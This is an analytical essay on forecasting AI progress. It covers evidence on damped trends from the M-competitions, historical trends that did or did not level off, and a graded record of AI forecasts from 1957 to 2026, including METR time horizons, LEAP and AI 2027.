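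The best tests of damping come from the M-competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The organisers collect many time series, such as company sales and economic statistics, and withhold the last values of each. Forecasters then use the earlier values to predict the withheld ones.

The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series. According to *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020), the method with the lowest average percentage error ignored trends. It took a weighted average of recent values, adjusted for the seasons, and projected it forward as a flat line.

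Gardner and McKenzie then tried damping on the same series. Damping cut their method's average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The improvement was small for forecasts one step ahead (from 8.7% to 8.3%) and larger for those 18 steps ahead (from 24.8% to 21.7%). Two decades later, in *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner still found it difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series.

But damping hardly helped with the yearly series, most of which had strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie's method chose φ from each series' history, and in a smaller sample of 111 series it damped only about a fifth of the yearly ones. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones, whose trends were much more erratic. A rival system damped every series, and when a trend was strong, its long-range forecasts fell well below the actual values.

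Later competitions also favoured weaker trends. The most accurate method in the third, which had 3,003 series, estimated a straight-line trend and used half of it. The fourth had 100,000 series. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) put damping trends first among the principles they drew from this research. A very simple method of theirs, which also halves the trend, had an average error about 13.5% lower than a no-change forecast. Hardly any method beat the no-change forecast on daily series, which were mostly financial.

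Averaging different forecasts helped too. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in the fourth competition combined forecasts, according to the abstract of *The M4 Competition*.

On this evidence, a damped trend is the best single default for a large, mixed collection of series, though by a modest margin. It is less clear that AI belongs in such a collection. Castle and colleagues imitated the competition's yearly series by simulating growth of about 3% a year with typical shocks of 6%, so a single shock could easily hide a year's growth. In Farmer and Lafond's data on transistors, the yearly improvement was twice the size of a typical shock. METR's horizons, which have grown several-fold a year, look more like transistors, and the competitions give little reason to damp forecasts of such strong trends over the next year or two.

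### The rule of conservatism

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, turned findings like these into a general rule, "be conservative". They first took this to mean that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, but they dropped that definition because less change is sometimes the less reasonable forecast. If a company with a small share of the market for baked beans cuts its price by 20%, a forecaster who predicts unchanged sales is ignoring what people know about prices. They therefore call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with everything people know about the situation and forecasting methods.

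They found eight papers that measured the effect of damping on unstable series. Damping reduced errors by 12% on average and improved accuracy in all but one paper. They also recommend damping when the trend conflicts with the forces experts think are at work, when the forecast covers a longer period than the data, and when the recent trend runs opposite to the long-term one.

Under the second test, forecasters should damp METR's trend for dates beyond about 2033. For a trend that began with reasoning models, the cutoff is about 2028. But the evidence for this test is thin, because it comes from a single paper about sales of new medicines. Averaging the growth of similar products improved that paper's forecasts, but the paper didn't test damping.

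Armstrong and colleagues make an exception for steady trends with strong causes that are likely to persist. Their example is Moore's law, by which computer performance doubles about every two years. They argue that it would not be conservative to predict a slowdown without strong evidence that the causes had changed. The same exception would let forecasters extrapolate AI progress by default, but only if they can say what drives the progress and why it will continue, which is the explanation Yarrow Bouchard asked Schubert for.

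Other forecasting researchers supported much of this advice but objected to making it a rule. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, said the advice suits the average situation but forecasters should not apply it automatically, and that no extrapolation method works for every problem. Soyer and Hogarth, in a reply also called *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), raised the importance of highly improbable events. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* warned that the word "conservative" could mislead, and called for more research on whether the advice works for forecasts of probabilities and ranges as well as single numbers.

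Armstrong and colleagues replied in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) that their critics had not challenged the logic or the evidence for the rule. They also estimated that breaking the rule once would raise a forecast's error by 44%. That figure is an average across very different pieces of advice, several of which are each based on a single paper.

The rule also leaves open who decides what people know. Armstrong and Green had earlier audited the United Nations climate panel's global warming forecasts and concluded that they broke 72 of 89 forecasting principles. In the 2015 paper, they and Graefe still called the panel's methods invalid. But the panel based its forecasts on the physics of greenhouse gases, and the world has continued to warm roughly as it projected, so a good understanding of causes can matter more than following a checklist of methods.

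### Bends that forecasters called too early

Astral Codex Ten gives two examples from outside AI of forecasters who kept predicting that a trend was about to flatten, one of which is the United Nations' birth rate projections. For countries with falling birth rates, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling at much the same pace. South Korea's decline may have levelled off in 2025, while the declines in Colombia and Chile continued.

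But population forecasters have also relied too much on recent trends, according to a 1950 review cited by Armstrong and colleagues. They also describe a method that predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from thirty. The United Nations' error therefore doesn't prove that extending the latest trend is the safe choice for birth rates.

The other example is solar power. In one yearly outlook after another, the International Energy Agency expected the amount of solar power added each year to level off or even fall, but that amount kept growing quickly.

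Full extrapolation didn't do well here either. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They presented this as a rough comparison with the agency's optimistic scenario, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar growth has since been closer to 30% a year. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. A damped trend would have fallen between the agency's forecast, which was too low, and the exponential, which was too high.

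Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They noted that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from past production would have been far too optimistic. This could matter for AI, because forecasts of data centres and revenue are more like forecasts of production than of cost.

### Bends that came

Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as one of his examples of a trend that ended. A British jet fighter set a record of about 975 km/h in 1945, and an American spy plane raised it to about 3,530 km/h in 1976. The 1976 record still stands. If the record had kept growing at the same exponential rate, it would now be nearly 29,000 km/h, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

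Even this bend depends on which aircraft count. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew at about twice the record speed in 1967, but it was launched in mid-air from a bomber. Going faster was physically possible, but governments had little use for a faster aeroplane, and satellites could do much of the spying.

Rapid growth in processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, ended more abruptly. Intel's 486 chip ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and its Pentium 4 passed 3 gigahertz in 2002, so speeds doubled about every two years. Another 21 years at that pace would have given almost 6,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips of 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz.

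Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. Chipmakers had kept power under control by lowering voltages as transistors shrank, but by the mid-2000s they could lower them very little further, and faster clocks produced more heat than a chip could get rid of. Engineers could see this coming, though no one could have predicted it from a chart of clock speeds alone.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helped with tasks that a program could split up, but much less with tasks that had to happen in order. A forecaster who extended the trend in computer chips in 2002 could therefore have been nearly right about transistor counts but wrong by a factor of a thousand about clock speed. AI forecasters face the same risk when they use one measure of progress to predict another.

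### Whether these cases were chosen for how they ended

All four cases were chosen with their outcomes already known. Alexander includes birth rates and solar power in a "Hall Of Fame" of misidentified sigmoids because forecasters predicted a bend too early. Sceptics cite airspeed and clock speeds because those trends stopped. Examples selected this way can't show how often trends stop.

A fair count would start with every trend that people were following at some past date and check which ones continued. The M-competitions come closest to this, since the organisers hid the outcomes and scored every series, but most of the series come from business and economics. Farmer and Lafond's technologies are more like AI, but their selection depended partly on how the trends turned out. So the cases mainly show what can end a trend, such as heat or a lack of buyers. The scored tests are better evidence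 about which default to use.

### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula is probably the most useful result for AI, because it gives an error range for forecasts based on a short record. Suppose that AI progress has a steady underlying pace, horizons double every 196 days, as they have on average since 2019, and a typical yearly shock is one doubling, a figure invented for this example. The forecast for five years ahead is then about 9.3 doublings. With seven years of data, the typical error is 2.9 doublings, or a factor of almost eight in task length.

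The same error is much smaller when expressed in time. At 1.9 doublings a year, an error of 2.9 doublings means AI would typically reach the forecast level about a year and a half early or late. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to about two years. A fast trend therefore makes the level very hard to forecast but the date less so, provided the trend continues at all.

Measurement is a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1980 as in 2010, but Farmer and Lafond's data on televisions track the price of a set without accounting for improvements in quality. AI has no unit as stable as the kilowatt-hour. Changing the tasks was enough to change METR's estimate of the doubling time, and a forecaster who learns from past errors can't easily tell such a change from a real change in the rate of progress.

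Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of a central bank that forecasts rising house prices, raises interest rates and so brings prices down. With AI, a forecast of rapid progress can attract the investment that makes it come true, or lead governments to slow that progress. Chip companies used Moore's law as a shared target for decades, which may be one reason it lasted so long.

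Relying on expert judgement does not clearly solve these problems. Makridakis and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that most experts were no more accurate than simple extrapolation of current trends. A 2022 tournament made a similar comparison for AI by including an algorithm that extended trends.

The largest difference is that AI may speed up its own development. All the damped forecasts assume that growth slows or stays the same. Gardner and McKenzie's formula allows φ to be greater than 1, which makes each step larger than the last, but they called this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. None of their evidence came from a technology that does research on itself.

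Computers are a partial precedent, since engineers have long used them to design better computers. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computers improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of up to about 50 years. This gives some support to forecasts in which AI progress accelerates. But computing accelerated so slowly that a constant rate of improvement described it well for decades, whereas forecasts like *AI 2027*'s require noticeable acceleration within a few years.

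## What AI forecasters predicted and what happened

Few people scored forecasts about AI before 2021, because hardly anyone made numerical predictions about a measured AI ability for a specific date. The early record is mostly confident statements by famous researchers.

### Early over-optimism, 1956 to 1973

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a standard work on logic. In 1957 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. The theorem took about as long, until 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve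 for some 60 years.

Later forecasts were broader. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, expected researchers to solve most of the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he denied saying so. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and Britain cut most of the field's funding.

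These forecasts were decades too early, but none of them extended a measured trend. Simon and Newell reasoned from a few programs that worked on small problems. The same methods failed on larger problems, because the number of steps a program might have to search grows exponentially. The episode is therefore weak evidence about extrapolation, though it is good evidence that a promising start can make experts too optimistic. Some sceptics were embarrassed too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had ridiculed the state of computer chess, lost a game to a program in 1967.

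### Jacob Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years. Two were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the broad exam of academic knowledge. The other two tested how well models recognise actions in videos and classify images subtly altered to fool them.

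| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model almost reached that in 2022. Google published the result days before the deadline, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the contest had closed a week earlier.

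The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the two tests for language models, at a time when companies were scaling up those models quickly. They were nearly right about videos and slightly too optimistic about altered images, where researchers had been making slow progress.

Steinhardt collected new forecasts for June 2023 from several groups, including the forecasting site Metaculus, and added his own. After Minerva's surprising results, forecasters expected much more progress, and the results on MATH and MMLU were far closer to their forecasts. Steinhardt judged that he and Metaculus had done best.

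### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

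| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts' real advantage was smaller because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Both groups did badly on the olympiad question, with Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

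The groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

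The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI. Across all the short-run questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either, although they did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the one that extended the trend.

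Many of the 38 questions suited the algorithms because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, predicting no change and extending the trend often give nearly the same answer, and both are usually close to the outcome. The overall result therefore doesn't show how well either algorithm would have done on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

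The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. On one question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. The short-run results can't show which group's estimate was more sensible, but the outcome in 2030 will help.

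### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project evaluated the survey's median forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for a new reasoning model, o3, that sharply raised some of the benchmark scores. The table starts from the scores after o3, and its last column gives the error of a forecast that those scores would not change.

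| Benchmark | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 47 points |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 48.1 points |
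| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 16.7 points |
| Average size of error | | | | about 10 points | about 30 points |

The median forecast was about three times as accurate as a forecast of no change. It was also close on a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 0.61 to 1.1. It reached 1.13, though that score covered only five of the seven problems.

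Half of the total error on the four percentage benchmarks came from Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen forecasters and found that some had judged the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those scores might bring more scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters overestimated progress and did only slightly better than someone who predicted no change. They had plausible reasons to expect a higher score, since companies worked hard to raise scores on this benchmark, the tasks suited reasoning models, and scores on other tests had climbed quickly once they passed the middle of the scale. Epoch AI still finds it slightly puzzling that the score did not get closer to 90%, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

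People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. That makes sense if they disagree mainly about what the scores imply for real work.

The forecasters did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected the combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, which accounts for some of the error. But they also underestimated growth. Many assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, which would have raised the correct starting figure to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

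Forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. In 2024, about 0.4% of Americans polled named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

The survey also covered the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score over the three questions is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the low forecast for weapons, which reflected doubts that models could give useful help to people without expert training.

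### Time horizons and Cotra's forecasts

Some people close to the field thought 2025 might bring much faster progress than it did. Before that year's models came out, Greenblatt found the arguments for this reasonably compelling, particularly for programming tasks whose results a computer can easily check. In that scenario, METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 held the record that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

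Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made the opposite error in her forecast for 2026. In January, her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. After METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, she raised it to over 100 hours in a Planned Obsolescence post on March 5.

Because METR's estimate for that model had such a wide error range, Cotra also considered AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. These projects would take people weeks or months, though the agents had unusually precise instructions. She also argued that long projects may be easier than their length suggests. A month of programming, unlike an hour of debugging, divides quite naturally into parts that several people can work on, so an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage much larger projects by planning them and delegating the parts.

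Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of 27 hours in November, using METR's newer, harder tasks. Cotra's January forecast looks excellent against that figure and her revision looks far too high, but the change in tasks makes the comparison less reliable.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours on the earlier tasks to 27 hours a year later implies doubling about every five months, slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. But the new tasks give lower figures for the same ability. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months all year, the record on the earlier tasks would now be about 50 hours. That is above the 40 hours Cotra gave as her 80th percentile in January, and about half her revised guess.

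So her January median was too low or about right, depending on the tasks. With a few weeks of the year left, her revision still looks too high. She correctly predicted in the same post that METR would struggle to create tasks that could measure the best models through the end of the year. By May, the old set could no longer measure them reliably.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. When METR finished its investigation of Anthropic in October, people still led the research there. One case isn't enough to judge the estimate, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

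Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research this year were too low. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR later put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, and even the lower end of its error range, 1.5, was above Greenblatt's range.

### LEAP, a panel that forecasts every month

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Because the surveys are repeated, researchers can see whether people correct their mistakes.

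The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists badly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

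But a commenter noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that some model could solve, a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

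The size of this error depends on the rest of the year, but the medians imply slow progress. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31, the horizon would have to double every 216 days. The table compares the medians with METR's long-run doubling time (196 days) and its doubling time since 2023 (131 days), both applied here to the 80% horizon.

| Basis of the forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
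|---|---|
| No change from April | 1.5 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |

The experts and superforecasters thus made forecasts close to the long-run trend, whether or not they had calculated it, but well below the trend of the previous three years.

They predicted even slower progress when LEAP asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The May result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At either of METR's paces, models would reach eight hours between November 2026 and the end of January 2027.

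In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored these and other forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was higher than most panellists expected, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd did better on the 80% horizon, which he predicted would reach about six hours by the end of 2026. In October that still looked right.

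Todd gives two reasons for the forecasts that were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between it and the old trend. The faster trend continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended on the method of extrapolation, but the choice of starting point could matter even more. The best score was 2% just before o3 came out in December 2024, and 40.7% a year later. A forecaster who assumed the score would keep rising by the same number of points per year would have predicted about 70% for September 2026. One who extended the growth in the odds of success would have predicted about 90%, closer to the actual 94%. If both had started from o3's 24%, only days later, they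 would have predicted about 53% and 55%.

LEAP's forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. So far, they have been right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

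Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the panel who answered both times raised their average estimate of AI's impact on society in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. When the two groups disagreed, superforecasters had usually expected less progress than experts, but they now expected more on the eight-hour tasks.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

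The largest error in the record concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who follows AI far more closely than most people, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027.

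In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The researchers had expected this to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge solved a second Millennium problem by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

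Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This was a reasonable view in 2025, and many mathematicians held it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to forecast the breakthroughs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Unlike the benchmark forecasts, these questions offered no trend to extend, because AI had solved none of the Millennium problems. The researchers had to judge how hard the problems were for a machine, and they were off by decades. Simon and Newell made the same kind of judgement in 1957 and were off by decades in the other direction.

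### How AI 2027 has done

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains dozens of dated predictions, and two of its writers graded those for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested about 75%.

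| Prediction for 2025 | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the writers combined the numbers. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, they averaged within each category and then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The writers had reasons for preferring the first method, although it gives their predictions the lowest score of the three.

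METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the *AI 2027* model that matches the scenario's pace of AI progress. But the line on the *AI 2027* chart published in 2025 contained a mistake and rose faster. Actual growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that line, so readers who relied on the chart got a much too aggressive forecast.

The corrected run stayed close to METR's measurements through 2025, but it reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured in May, the horizon would have to double every 45 days. That is almost three times as fast as METR's 131-day pace, so the forecast is almost certainly too high. A year of agreement with the data did not show that the run's upward curve was right.

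Revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion that month. Anthropic had already passed the scenario's figure of $55 billion for 2026.

*AI 2027* also predicted that AI would make the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it measures how quickly scores on an index are rising, and AI accounts for only part of the increase. It is safer to call the prediction roughly on schedule, although thezvi reads METR's finding as several months ahead of the scenario. In February the scenario's writers thought the prediction was behind schedule, partly because programmers in a METR trial of early-2025 tools took longer when they used AI.

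Their descriptions of events have held up well. They correctly predicted that AI agents able to order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users, while coding agents quietly changed how programmers work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also modelled AI timelines, finds an unnerving number of parallels with real events, but warns that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right or measure how close they were.

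The most important predictions are for 2027, when the scenario has AI automate coding and then advance to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, the writers put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

### Predictions by prominent people

Forecasts that were too high are easiest to find among public statements by prominent people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the best-known statements. By September it had settled five and counted four of those as misses.

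- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do their job better.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

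The only success was the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, the outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3%.

These are high-profile predictions, and people tend to remember bold ones. Some of the verdicts are also debatable, since Altman's prediction could count as true or false depending on what "join the workforce" means. Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He found that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. They were too optimistic, but their errors were much smaller than those of the researchers who expected to wait until 2054.

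The yearly State of AI Report has a longer record and grades its own predictions. Of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, 31 came true, eight partly did and 20 failed. Of the ten from 2025, two came true and five partly did. Most of the predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so getting about half right is better than it sounds. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well without telling readers anything useful.

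### Errors by kind of question

The table sorts the forecasts by whether they underestimated progress, got it about right or overestimated it. The entries are not independent, because many of them underestimated the same fast progress in 2025 and 2026, and the same people took part in several of the exercises.

| Kind of question | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's first contest and the 2022 tournament; Cybench and OSWorld in the AI Digest survey; LEAP on LiveCodeBench Pro | Video recognition in Steinhardt's contest; RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey | Altered images in Steinhardt's contest; SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* |
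| Time horizons | LEAP for the end of 2026, on present trends | Cotra in January 2026, if the new tasks are comparable; *AI 2027*'s corrected run for 2025 | *AI 2027*'s published chart for 2025 and its corrected run for 2026; probably Cotra's revision |
| Landmarks in mathematics and chess | The olympiad in the 2022 tournament; AI researchers and Todd on Millennium problems | Schmidt in 2025 | Simon and Newell in 1957 |
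| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest survey for 2025; superforecasters and *AI 2027* for 2026 | *AI 2027* for 2025 | Possibly Todd for 2026 |
| AI's effect on AI research | Greenblatt for 2026 | *AI 2027* for 2026, on a different measure | |
| Effects on work and public opinion | LEAP on the share of work tasks that AI assists | LEAP on output and employment so far | AI Digest survey on public concern; Hinton on radiologists |
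| Human-level AI by a given date | | | Simon in 1965; Musk for 2025 |
| Climate technology | | | Hydrogen costs and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament |

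## What a track record can and cannot justify

As Todd argues, most recent errors in forecasts of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue were underestimates. But the conclusion that forecasters should now assume faster progress is incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

LEAP's experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, while METR's trend since 2023 implied 5.8 hours. If the year does end at 5.8 hours, the experts will have been too low by a factor of 1.7 and the trend will have been exactly right. Multiplying next year's trend forecast by 1.7 would then correct the trend for the experts' mistake. Errors like theirs are a reason to expect more than the experts do, but expecting more than the trend requires evidence that the trend itself was too slow.

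### Counting the events that did not happen

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that then occurred. Those four results alone don't show whether the forecasts were too low, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the superforecasters made 40 forecasts of about 10% and four came true, they were perfectly calibrated, but if they made only eight, their forecasts were far too low.

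A test of their calibration therefore has to include the unlikely AI results that didn't occur. It should also include the Forecasting Research Institute's resolved questions on indicators of AI progress other than these benchmarks. When critics said Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance, Metaculus similarly replied that this verdict depended partly on using only a small subset of its questions, and that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

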